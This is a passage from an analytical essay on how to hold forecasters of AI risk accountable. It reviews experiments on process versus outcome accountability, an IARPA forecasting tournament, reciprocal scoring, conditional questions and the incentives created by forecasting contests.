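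These failed replications concern choices about money, so they don't directly contradict Tetlock and Kim, whose participants made predictions. But they show that the result of a single accountability experiment can be wrong, even if it is much cited and has a plausible explanation. Tetlock and Kim's gain in accuracy needs a similarly close replication with a larger sample, especially since Ruscio found no such gain.

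### Which claims hold up

The 2019 review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, was more favourable, but its method shows only the direction of effects. In a supplement, Aleksovska and colleagues explain that they scored each positive result as 1, each negative result as −1 and each null result as 0, then averaged the scores. Two positive results and one null result give 0.67 regardless of how large the improvements were, and a small experiment counts as much as a large one.

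The review also relied mostly on published articles and books. Experiments that find no effect are often harder to publish, so the published record probably makes accountability look more effective than it is. The search stopped at 2016, so it included Simonson and Staw's original experiment but none of the failed replications.

The claim that accountability makes people work harder has stronger support. Experiments have most often found that accountability lengthens decision times, according to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, the Dutch study in which accountable judges and other legal professionals remembered more evidence. It also reports that accountability protected people from recency bias, which is giving too much weight to whatever they read last. Avoiding this bias is an improvement even when nobody knows the right verdict, because the order of the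 pages has no bearing on whether the accused is guilty.

However, professionals may benefit less than students from being held accountable. In the earlier Dutch samples, where telling participants they would be held accountable had no measurable effect, almost half of the professional regulators recalled the evidence without a mistake, compared with 8% of the students. A company's most experienced assessors may already do much of the checking that a review is meant to encourage.

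There is moderately good evidence that accountability makes people less overconfident, though the effect is usually small and accountability made Brown's advertising staff more overconfident. The evidence that it makes predictions more accurate is weaker. It comes mainly from Tetlock and Kim, with some support from Mero and Motowidlo's ratings, while Ruscio, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, and the experiments in Berlin and Basel found no overall gain. The dilution experiment suggests that accountability can make people more swayed by irrelevant evidence, but the results with auditors make it doubtful that this applies to professionals.

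An organisation that asks its forecasters for reasons can therefore expect more effort and perhaps more modest forecasts, but the forecasters may not get better at telling which dangers are real. To find out, it would have to score calibration and discrimination separately, because a better average score could come from either.

Most of these experiments also lasted only one session. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang et al., 2017) points out that participants had little or no chance to learn from experience, and that the experimenters already knew the correct answers and the best methods. Reviewers of AI risk forecasts usually know neither. But a forecaster who answers to the same reviewers for months can find out which objections were sound and use them in the next forecast, a benefit that a one-hour experiment could not show.

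## Should forecasters answer for their reasoning or their results?

In a ten-month forecasting tournament, people who answered only for accuracy made the best forecasts. Most earlier research had found that people usually judged better when they had to answer for their reasoning. The tournament gave people a chance to learn, which one-hour experiments do not.

### The case for judging the reasoning

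The usual argument for process accountability is that it makes people less anxious about bad luck and gives them something to work on. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, who already wants one and learns nothing about how to get it.

Several experiments support this view. Brtek and Motowidlo asked people to watch recorded job interviews and predict how well the candidates would perform. According to *What I do or how I do it* (2021), those who answered for their process worked more systematically and predicted more accurately than those who answered for results. In *How to improve project funding decisions*, van Rinsum (2020) describes an experiment that used eye-tracking to follow how 83 students studied information about projects competing for funding. Students with a process focus made better decisions and chose the best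 project more often.

The reason process accountability helps is less clear. In *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral thesis from Rotterdam, Sluga found only one study that had measured stress under both kinds of accountability, and the levels were about the same. Simonson and Staw's result on failing investments, another standard argument for process accountability, did not replicate.

Sluga also points out that organisations ultimately care about results and value a good process mainly as a way to get them. If people can satisfy a reviewer without improving their judgments, process accountability may reward the wrong thing.

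### Simple and complicated tasks

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments testing whether the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. In the first, 131 students learned to predict how popular mobile phones would be with elderly customers from each phone's colour, shape and number of buttons. They made 120 predictions and saw the correct answer after each one. Some expected an interview about how they made their predictions, while the others knew that only accuracy would count.

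For half of the students, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity:

popularity = 1 + 3a + 2b + c + random error

Here a, b and c each equal 1 or 0, depending on the phone's features. Suppose being red, being tall and having five buttons each count as 1. A red, wide phone with five buttons then has a popularity of 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 5, before the random error. For the other students, only combinations of features mattered, so red might make a tall phone more popular and a wide one less popular.

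People held accountable for their process predicted better than those held accountable for outcomes when the effects of a phone's features added up, and about equally well when the features interacted. De Langhe and colleagues concluded that process accountability encourages people to work out a rule for each feature. Such rules are useful when the effects add up but misleading when the features interact. With interacting features, people do better by remembering similar phones, and process accountability did not improve their use of memory. Similar performance on the interacting task does not show that outcome accountability is better for complicated problems, although *What I do or how I do it* describes the result that way.

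Many AI risks depend on combinations of abilities. A model that knows a lot about pathogens may be of little use to a novice who can't do the laboratory work, and a model that is good at solving laboratory problems may be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to make. A model with both abilities could be much more dangerous than either ability alone suggests. An assessor who rates the abilities one at a time could write a clear justification and still miss this danger.

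However, in the Berlin and Basel experiments, which tested a similar idea with imaginary bugs, explaining estimates did not change people's strategies. The benefit on simple tasks is uncertain too. Sluga repeated the simple phone task with students from the same university's pool, and one of the original researchers checked the materials. Process accountability again seemed to help, but the effect was about half as large, and the data were consistent with no effect.

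Sluga also asked the students for the probability that each prediction was close to the truth, and calculated Brier scores for these probabilities. Process accountability did not improve the scores. For some students, two of the phone's features had no effect on popularity, much like the irrelevant details in the dilution experiment. Process accountability did not noticeably affect how well these students coped with those features.

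### The tournament

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang and colleagues used the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January 2015 or whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They could update their probabilities until each question closed. Nearly all had completed four years of higher education, and 39% had taken part the year before.

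Every forecaster began with 90 minutes of training in ten guidelines, such as checking how often similar events had happened, adjusting forecasts as time passed, and reviewing mistakes. The researchers then randomly divided the forecasters into three groups of just over 600. One group answered only for accuracy, one only for reasoning, and one for both equally. In each group, about a third worked alone and the rest in teams.

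To evaluate reasoning, Chang and colleagues gave forecasters a process score from 0 to 100. Half of it came from their behaviour. The researchers looked through data from the previous three years for habits that went with accuracy and chose four:

- how many forecasts a person made per question
- how many links they included in their written explanations
- how many news stories they opened on the site
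- how many explanations they submitted as "key comments", their best work.

Forecasters knew roughly how this half of the score worked but did not know which habits counted, so they could not easily game it.

The other half came from trained forecasters who were not competing with them. These raters scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on how useful it was and how well it applied the training. They did not see the writer's name or probability, so a writer couldn't gain points by guessing which number the raters favoured. An average of almost 11 people rated each explanation, and the researchers corrected for unusually harsh or lenient raters.

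The groups also differed in the feedback they received. Outcome-accountable forecasters got a Brier score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Process-accountable forecasters got a process score once a month, and for the first three months they saw examples of good explanations instead of their own peer ratings. The hybrid group received both. Everyone could find out how each question turned out, but process-accountable forecasters did not get their accuracy scores until the season ended. The outcome group's advantage could therefore come partly from more frequent and more useful feedback.

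A sample letter in the article's supplement raises another doubt. In the first sentence, the researchers tell process-accountable forecasters that their evaluation depends on accuracy. They then explain how the process score works. If the forecasters received the letter in this form, some may have been unsure what they were answering for.

### Who forecast best

Each day, the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the average. They used the two-sided Brier score, on which a 50% forecast always scores 0.5.

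| What forecasters answered for | Feedback during the season | Brier score of the averaged forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About three times a month | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and reasoning | Both kinds | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | Monthly | 0.33 |
| Neither | None | 0.41 |

The study's weakest comparison is between accountability and no accountability. The group with no accountability scored 0.41, which suggests that any accountability is much better than none, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomly assign people to that group. Its members joined after reading about the tournament in the media, met fewer entry requirements, used a separate website, and received no training. The lack of training probably doesn't explain their poor score, because another untrained group, which was accountable for accuracy, scored 0.27. But weaker recruits or the lack of feedback could explain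 it.

The other three groups are easier to compare because the researchers assigned people to them at random. But about 20% of the process and hybrid groups dropped out, compared with about 15% of the outcome group, and this difference could have affected the results slightly.

The accountability groups differed much less in their members' individual scores than in the scores of their averaged forecasts. Individual Brier scores were 0.018 worse under process accountability than under outcome accountability, and the hybrid and outcome groups did not reliably differ. Working in a team improved individual scores by 0.028, somewhat more than the difference between process and outcome accountability.

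The gap between the averages may be larger because of how averaging works. For any event, on the one-sided scale,

average individual score = score of the averaged forecast + variance of the forecasts.

Suppose two people give probabilities of 60% and 80% to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average of their forecasts, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The 0.01 difference is the variance of their forecasts, which measures how much they disagree. If two groups have similar individual errors, the group whose members disagree more will have the better average forecast, because more of their errors cancel out.

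The results therefore suggest that outcome-accountable forecasters disagreed more, perhaps because they felt freer to depart from the guidelines they had all learned. This is uncertain, since Chang and colleagues calculated the individual and group results differently. But it could matter to a company that averages its assessors' estimates, because judging all the assessors by the same template might lead them to make the same mistakes.

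The advantage of outcome accountability also grew with time. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those held accountable for accuracy did better on later ones. The gap between the groups' averaged forecasts also widened as each question neared its closing date. Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to work better at first, because the guidelines would protect beginners from common errors.

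### Why good guidelines did not produce the best forecasts

Process-accountable forecasters had the most reason to follow the guidelines, but their forecasts were the worst of the three groups. The guidelines do not seem to have been the problem, since people in every group who reported using more of them were more accurate.

Chang and colleagues suggest that process accountability made people too concerned with following approved methods, while outcome accountability left them free to experiment and keep what worked. *What I do or how I do it* reports conflicting evidence from two surveys of employees, with 361 and 438 respondents, and a laboratory experiment with 211 participants. Process accountability was associated with more willingness to try new approaches, and outcome accountability with less.

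The difference may depend on whether people have an official method to conform to, which Patil and colleagues saw as a risk in organisations. Forecasters in the tournament had ten guidelines and knew that raters would look for them, so they could easily satisfy the raters by following them. Sluga notes that in earlier research, outcome accountability worked better than process accountability when the process people had to follow didn't suit the task.

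The process score may also have rewarded good writing more than good forecasting. More accurate forecasters tended to write explanations that the raters found useful, but the correlation was only 0.27. Process-accountable forecasters earned higher ratings than outcome-accountable ones mostly because their explanations were longer and they reported using more guidelines. An AI company's assessor could similarly impress a reviewer by writing a longer risk report without making its probabilities more accurate.

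### More persuasive explanations

Process accountability did make explanations more useful to others. In one example from the supplement, a forecaster gave a 15% chance that somebody would officially announce a no-fly zone over Syria, explaining that the zone would require hundreds of American aircraft, cost about a billion dollars a month, and lack a United Nations mandate. Another forecaster read the explanation without seeing the 15% and lowered their own estimate from 30% to 15%. No announcement came, so the second forecaster's one-sided Brier score improved from 0.09 to about 0.02.

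Readers changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading a process-accountable explanation, 9.9% after a hybrid one and 8.2% after an outcome-accountable one. In all three groups, 85% of these changes made the reader more accurate, and the average improvement was about the same. Process-accountable explanations therefore helped readers more overall because they prompted more changes.

This benefits organisations whose assessors write for others, because a minister or outside reviewer can learn more from a forecast that comes with a clear explanation. But more persuasive forecasters are not necessarily more accurate. Of the three groups, the one that persuaded readers most often also had the worst forecasts.

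Hybrid accountability, which judges forecasters on both their reasoning and their accuracy, is a good compromise. Hybrid forecasters were individually about as accurate as those who answered only for accuracy, and their explanations were almost as persuasive as those of forecasters who answered only for their reasoning. The hybrid group's averaged forecasts were slightly less accurate than the accuracy-only group's. Chang and colleagues tested only an equal split between reasoning and accuracy, so other weightings might work better.

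### Does the wider research agree?

The tournament tested only one version of each kind of accountability. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* combined the tournament with eight other experiments in 2022 and found no reliable overall difference between outcome and process accountability. People did better under outcome accountability on complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, and better under process accountability on simple ones, by 0.96 standard deviations. The analysis has too many problems to support a rule that organisations should use outcome accountability for forecasting AI risk, even though that task is clearly complex.

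The results of the nine experiments vary far more than chance would explain. An estimated 96% of the variation between results comes from real differences between the experiments (a statistic called I²). That share was still 92% among the complex tasks and 84% among the simple ones, so complexity does not explain most of the variation. The published margins of error are narrow enough to suggest that the calculation treated all the experiments as measurements of a single effect. Allowing the true effect to differ between experiments would make the margin for complex tasks roughly three to four times as wide, and it could easily include no difference.

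The meta-analysis also has errors in its table of experiments. The table gives the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for the forecasting tournament and for the second trial of a computer simulation whose first trial had only 90 participants. Those numbers match the tournament's solo forecasters, but in the wrong order, and the table omits the 806 process- and outcome-accountable forecasters who worked in teams. For another experiment, it lists 80 people under outcome accountability and none under process accountability, which would make a comparison impossible. The rows add up to 1,362 participants, while the text gives 1,080. The margins of error fit the smaller total better, so the calculations may have used the right numbers and the mistakes may be only in the table.

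The division into simple and complex tasks is also doubtful. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated each task, and only three of the nine experiments counted as simple. Predicting job applicants' performance counted as complex (a score of 2) if the job required abstract thinking, but simple (a score of 1) if it required orderly procedures. Inventing new products scored 0, the lowest possible complexity. The phone task appears only once, as complex, although de Langhe and colleagues designed simple and complicated versions to study the difference. The tournament is still much better evidence about forecasting than this combined result.

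### When can forecasters answer for results?

Outcome accountability needs many questions with clear answers and quick feedback, which the tournament provided. Over 135 questions, the gap between the averaged forecasts of the outcome and process groups was 3.6 times its standard error. With only ten similar questions, the same gap would have been about one standard error, which could easily be luck. Reaching two standard errors would take about 40 questions. These averages came from hundreds of people, and a single assessor's record would probably be noisier.

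Clear answers matter because an assessor who called a risk "low" could claim to have been right whether or not an incident followed. Quick feedback lets people change their methods while they still remember how they made the forecast. Chang and colleagues think their findings apply best to moderately uncertain questions, such as those that take one to two years to resolve.

Some forecasts about AI meet these conditions much better than others.

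| Forecast | Clear answer? | Time to an answer | Enough similar questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model will pass a specified test of dangerous abilities | Yes | Days or weeks | Yes, across several models |
| A company will disclose a security incident of a specified kind this quarter | Yes, if the wording is precise | Three months | Yes, across companies and over time |
| AI will increase the number of cyber attacks over two years | No, because nobody can observe the same years without AI | Two years | No |
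| A model will help cause a catastrophe within ten years | Yes, if the catastrophe happens and its cause is clear | Up to ten years | No |

Company assessors could start with the tests their employer already runs. Before each test, an assessor would write down the probability that the model will pass, and a colleague would run and mark the test so that the assessor could not influence the result. Fifty tests on one model would provide less evidence of the assessor's skill than fifty unrelated questions, because a single mistake, such as underestimating the model's general ability, might make the assessor wrong about most of the tests. A record covering several models would be a better guide.

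Government advisers could break a broad judgment into questions that can be settled by a set date. An adviser who expects AI to make cyber attacks easier could forecast whether investigators will publicly document a particular kind of AI-assisted attack by June. Public forecasters on sites such as Metaculus already answer questions like this.

Forecasts of catastrophe cannot provide this kind of feedback, so reviewers have to examine the reasoning or find substitutes for the missing outcomes. They can still use scored questions to test their own standards. Chang and colleagues had measured both the quality of explanations and the accuracy of forecasters, so they could check whether highly rated explanations came from accurate forecasters. A company could make the same comparison with its assessors' short-term forecasts. If the assessors whose reasoning is rated highest are no more accurate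 than their colleagues, reviewers have little reason to trust the same signs of quality in a forecast of catastrophe.

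## How can forecasts of rare or distant disasters be scored?

Suppose two people forecast a series of disasters. One gives each disaster a 1% chance and the other gives each a 10% chance. Each disaster that doesn't happen favours the lower forecast, but only by 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. A reader who starts out trusting both forecasters equally can multiply these ratios together, and needs about 32 independent non-events to reach odds of 20 to 1 for the lower forecast, because 1.1^32 is about 21. If each forecast covers one year, the reader has to wait 32 years.

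The wait gets longer as the probabilities shrink.

| Forecasts compared | Ratio after one non-event | Non-events needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 1.8 | 6 |
| 1% and 10% | 1.1 | 32 |
| 0.1% and 1% | 1.009 | 332 |

A disaster would be much stronger evidence than a non-event. Between forecasts of 1% and 10%, a single disaster favours the higher one by 10 to 1, which offsets about 24 non-events.

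Independent tests are hard to find. If 32 AI companies rely on the same safeguard and all get through a year safely, that counts as fewer than 32 independent tests, because a safeguard that works at one company will probably work at the others. Thirty-two safe years at one company are not much better, since the models at the end would have little in common with those at the start. Anyone who wants to score forecasts of catastrophe within a few years therefore has to score something else.

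### Related questions with early answers

One option is to score the same forecasters on related questions that can be answered sooner. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The 169 participants, superforecasters and experts on these threats, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

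According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

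Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts no change will also score well on catastrophes until one occurs, so a good score on questions like these may be weak evidence that a person can foresee a disaster.

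Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
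| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, expecting too much progress, and the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The superforecasters seem to have expected less change in general, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on green technology. The overall tie is therefore a poor guide to which group to believe about AI.

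A single misjudgment of the general pace of progress could explain all four AI results, so they do not prove that the experts understand AI better.

Other forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Early feedback gave everyone a chance to correct their forecasts. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

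The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score that AI would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The set contained only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points, but the model still matched the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030.

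### Does short-run skill carry over?

In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters with the best short-run scores did not agree about long-run risk, which makes those scores less useful for judging long-run forecasts. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter.

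Short-run skill may have nothing to do with beliefs about distant risks, but 38 questions may also be too few to show who is skilled. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, puts the number needed at around 100 unique questions. The project, which first identified superforecasters, took nine months to collect that much evidence.

Even 100 questions may not be enough to rank two forecasters. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, includes cases in which comparing two forecasters on 100 shared questions would give a statistically significant result less than half the time. One reader replied that the forecasters in these cases might be close in skill. If so, a company choosing between two good assessors would lose little by picking either one. But if their estimates of catastrophe differed ten-fold,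 the company would struggle to use their records to decide between the estimates.

Noisy scores also make real correlations harder to detect. Suppose a quarter of the variation in participants' short-run scores came from skill and the rest from luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that a sample of 169 people can distinguish from zero. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and a longer record should reduce this problem.

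Forecasting a catastrophe requires judgments that forecasting benchmarks does not, and asking more questions will not remove this difficulty. Someone might predict next year's benchmark scores almost perfectly and have no idea whether a model with those scores would lead to mass deaths, or whether governments would step in first. A poor short-run record is easier to interpret than a good one. If a forecaster keeps underestimating what models can do, and their low estimate of risk depends on models remaining weak, their errors are direct evidence against that estimate.

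The choice of questions therefore matters as much as the number. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends groups of early-warning questions that correlate strongly with the long-run danger but weakly with each other. Ten benchmarks that rise together provide little more information than one. An assessor worried about biological weapons would learn more from a mixture of questions, such as whether novices with AI help succeed at a laboratory task, whether safeguards withstand expert attacks, and whether companies that sell DNA start screening more of their orders.

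### Scoring forecasters against each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a method that gives people a score without waiting for the outcome. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two separate teams. Each person's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the median forecast of the other team:

score = (q − m)²

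Here q is the person's forecast, m is the other team's median, and a lower score is better. Forecasters can get their scores within days, even for a question about the year 2100.

The method relies on forecasters expecting the other team to be competent and honest. If I want to match a careful group that is trying to find the truth, my best move is to try to find it too. Karger and colleagues express this in a model where each forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize. The forecaster does best with a weighted average:

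report = (α × own best estimate + π × expected answer of the other team) ÷ (α + π)

The weight α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π measures how much they care about the prize. A forecaster who thinks the other team is unbiased expects that team's answer to equal their own best estimate, so they report that estimate whatever the weights are.

The argument fails when the forecaster expects the other team to be biased. Suppose an assessor believes a risk is 10%, expects the other team to say 2%, and cares three times as much about winning the prize for matching that team as about reporting the truth. The assessor's best report is then (10 + 3 × 2) ÷ 4 = 4%. Tetlock's theory predicts this kind of conformity among people who know their audience's views, and here the organiser's prize rewards it.

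Karger and colleagues argue that nobody has a reason to expect forecasters with excellent records to be biased. This is less convincing for AI, because superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected less AI progress than experts did. Anyone who has read the results could lower their own forecasts to match.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers may also avoid doing careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. Guessing zero takes no effort, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three say zero, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always does the careful work, and such work leads everyone to the same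 answer, they can match that person only by doing it themselves.

The method can also discourage forecasters from using information that only they have. Karger and colleagues think large teams solve this. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But outsiders have almost no chance of finding a confidential test result at an AI company. An assessor who had seen an alarming result and was scored on matching a team of outsiders would be rewarded for ignoring it.

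### How well has reciprocal scoring worked?

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. They asked ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month, on topics such as oil prices, the temperature in New York and new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned people to one of three groups and offered each group five $100 prizes. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

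The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the average error of the people whose prizes depended on luck. Lower numbers are better. The last column covers people's best guesses and the whole range of outcomes they considered likely or unlikely.

| Prizes depended on | People | Error of best guess | Error across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
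| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Accuracy (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters made best guesses about as accurate as those of people who tried to match reality, though they did slightly but reliably worse across the whole range. Both groups were more accurate and spent more time on the survey than people with no reason to be accurate.

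*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, points out that this design departed from the proposal. Participants predicted a separate panel of superforecasters instead of a similar group that was also predicting them. This change gave them a stronger reason to be truthful.

People trying to match the superforecasters' forecasts did not always succeed. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000. The matching group's median was about 122,000, close to the 118,000 from people trying to predict the real number, so the matching group had probably just reported what they believed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reciprocal score motivates people to make an effort, but weaker evidence that closeness to a panel's forecast is a good measure of accuracy, particularly on questions that stay open for decades.

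A second study shows what can go wrong. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters to predict American deaths from COVID-19, first with no change of policy and then under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams could not communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020.

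They also shared a large error. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. A participant who had forecast 300,000 for 2021 would have been far more accurate than the others but received a very poor reciprocal score.

Their ranking of policies is harder to judge, because nobody can observe the same year with a different policy. Later research supported the teams' view that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would do little. There was weaker support for their choice of a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, although the studies defined such orders differently. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted sometimes misreporting their true beliefs. Their estimates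 of the difference averaged about 15%.

The method can still be useful despite these errors, because somebody has to estimate the effects of policies and the alternative is often to give forecasters no score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* treats reciprocal scores as a "silver standard", to be trusted only when they reduce noise or bias or help to predict real events. It recommends pairing every question that is slow to resolve with a question about the other team's answer. As the real answers arrive, organisers can then check whether the people who were good at predicting the other team's answers were also good at predicting real events.

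Such scores may also help identify good forecasters sooner. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that when small groups, and even individuals, were selected for how closely they matched other people's judgments, their later forecasts were nearly as accurate as those of much larger crowds. But the approach is only as reliable as the crowd. In 2022, it would have favoured forecasters who shared the general underestimate of AI progress over the few who expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

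### Questions that depend on an early sign

Conditional questions connect a distant harm to something that people can observe sooner. A forecaster estimates how likely an early sign is, then how likely the harm is with and without it. The overall risk is

P(harm) = P(sign) × P(harm if sign) + P(no sign) × P(harm if no sign).

Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk of catastrophe this century is 10% if AI progresses rapidly by 2030 and 2% if it doesn't. The first gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the second gives it 60%, so their overall estimates are 3.6% and 6.8%. They can learn something about this disagreement by 2030, long before the century ends. If progress is rapid, the evidence will favour the second forecaster by 3 to 1.

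This would not help two forecasters who agreed about the pace of progress but disagreed about how dangerous it was. They could at least use conditional questions to find where they disagreed, then look for another sign that bears on that disagreement.

The expert panel answered questions of this type between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI would cause a catastrophe.

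| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute summarises this as a roughly five-fold increase in risk. The figures do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain why with an example from the pandemic. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths if the government orders people to wear them, because governments are more likely to give such an order when many people are already dying. Similarly, an expert who imagines rapid AI progress may also imagine companies racing each other and governments failing to act, which would be dangerous in themselves.

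Karger and colleagues asked their COVID-19 teams to suppose that a policy began immediately and that nothing else changed at first, in order to isolate the policy's effect. A question about AI could likewise ask how the risk would change if every leading company had to pause training tomorrow. But nobody could compare the answer with events unless the pause happened, and even then nobody could observe what would have happened without it. The COVID-19 teams used reciprocal scoring because their questions had the same problem.

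Outcomes will be a weak test of the panel's catastrophe forecasts too. Only one of the two scenarios can happen, so forecasts for the other can never be scored. If progress is rapid and no catastrophe follows by 2030, that outcome will favour a forecaster who said 0.1% over one who said 1% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.009.

The panel's forecasts of smaller harms are easier to score. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, the experts thought there was a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Together, those figures imply a chance of about 16% by 2031, which is high enough for researchers to start telling more accurate forecasters from less accurate ones within a decade if they ask about several kinds of event.

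Researchers can score forecasts of cybercrime losses sooner, because new figures are published regularly. Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the medians were $46 billion and $70 billion. These losses are an imperfect sign of greater dangers, because fraud could grow quickly without making a catastrophe more likely.

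Even a question with a deadline can be hard to settle. The panel gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, so anyone who had forecast early government action got no credit for being broadly right.

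Scenarios such as "rapid progress" are even harder to score, because somebody has to decide which one has come true. In an earlier wave, the institute planned to let the panel decide. It asked members to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report in late 2025 after readers pointed out the mistake.

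A share of votes is not the probability that a scenario will come true. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and everyone else "slow" would answer 23%, while being sure that the panel's verdict will be "slow". Another expert might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. They would also expect an average share of 23%, but would take the possibility of rapid progress much more seriously. A reader calculating the overall risk of catastrophe could easily have put the 23% into the formula above as the probability of rapid progress, although the institute had never asked the experts for that probability.

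## When do contests and reputations distort public forecasts?

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters care about the score itself. Many contests instead give a prize to whoever scores best, and a forecaster can then gain by reporting a probability they don't believe.

Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If both report 70%, they tie, and a coin toss gives each a 50% chance of winning. If one reports 71% while the other stays at 70%, the first scores better whenever the event happens, so their chance of winning rises to 70%. Reporting 90% would give them the same chance of winning. It would worsen their expected Brier score by (0.90 − 0.70)² = 0.04, but the prize depends only on which forecaster scores better, not on the margin.

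The honest rival's chance of winning has meanwhile fallen to 30%, but the rival can recover by reporting an even higher probability. Neither has a reason to stop until both report 100%, which gives each an expected Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.21 they would get by being honest.

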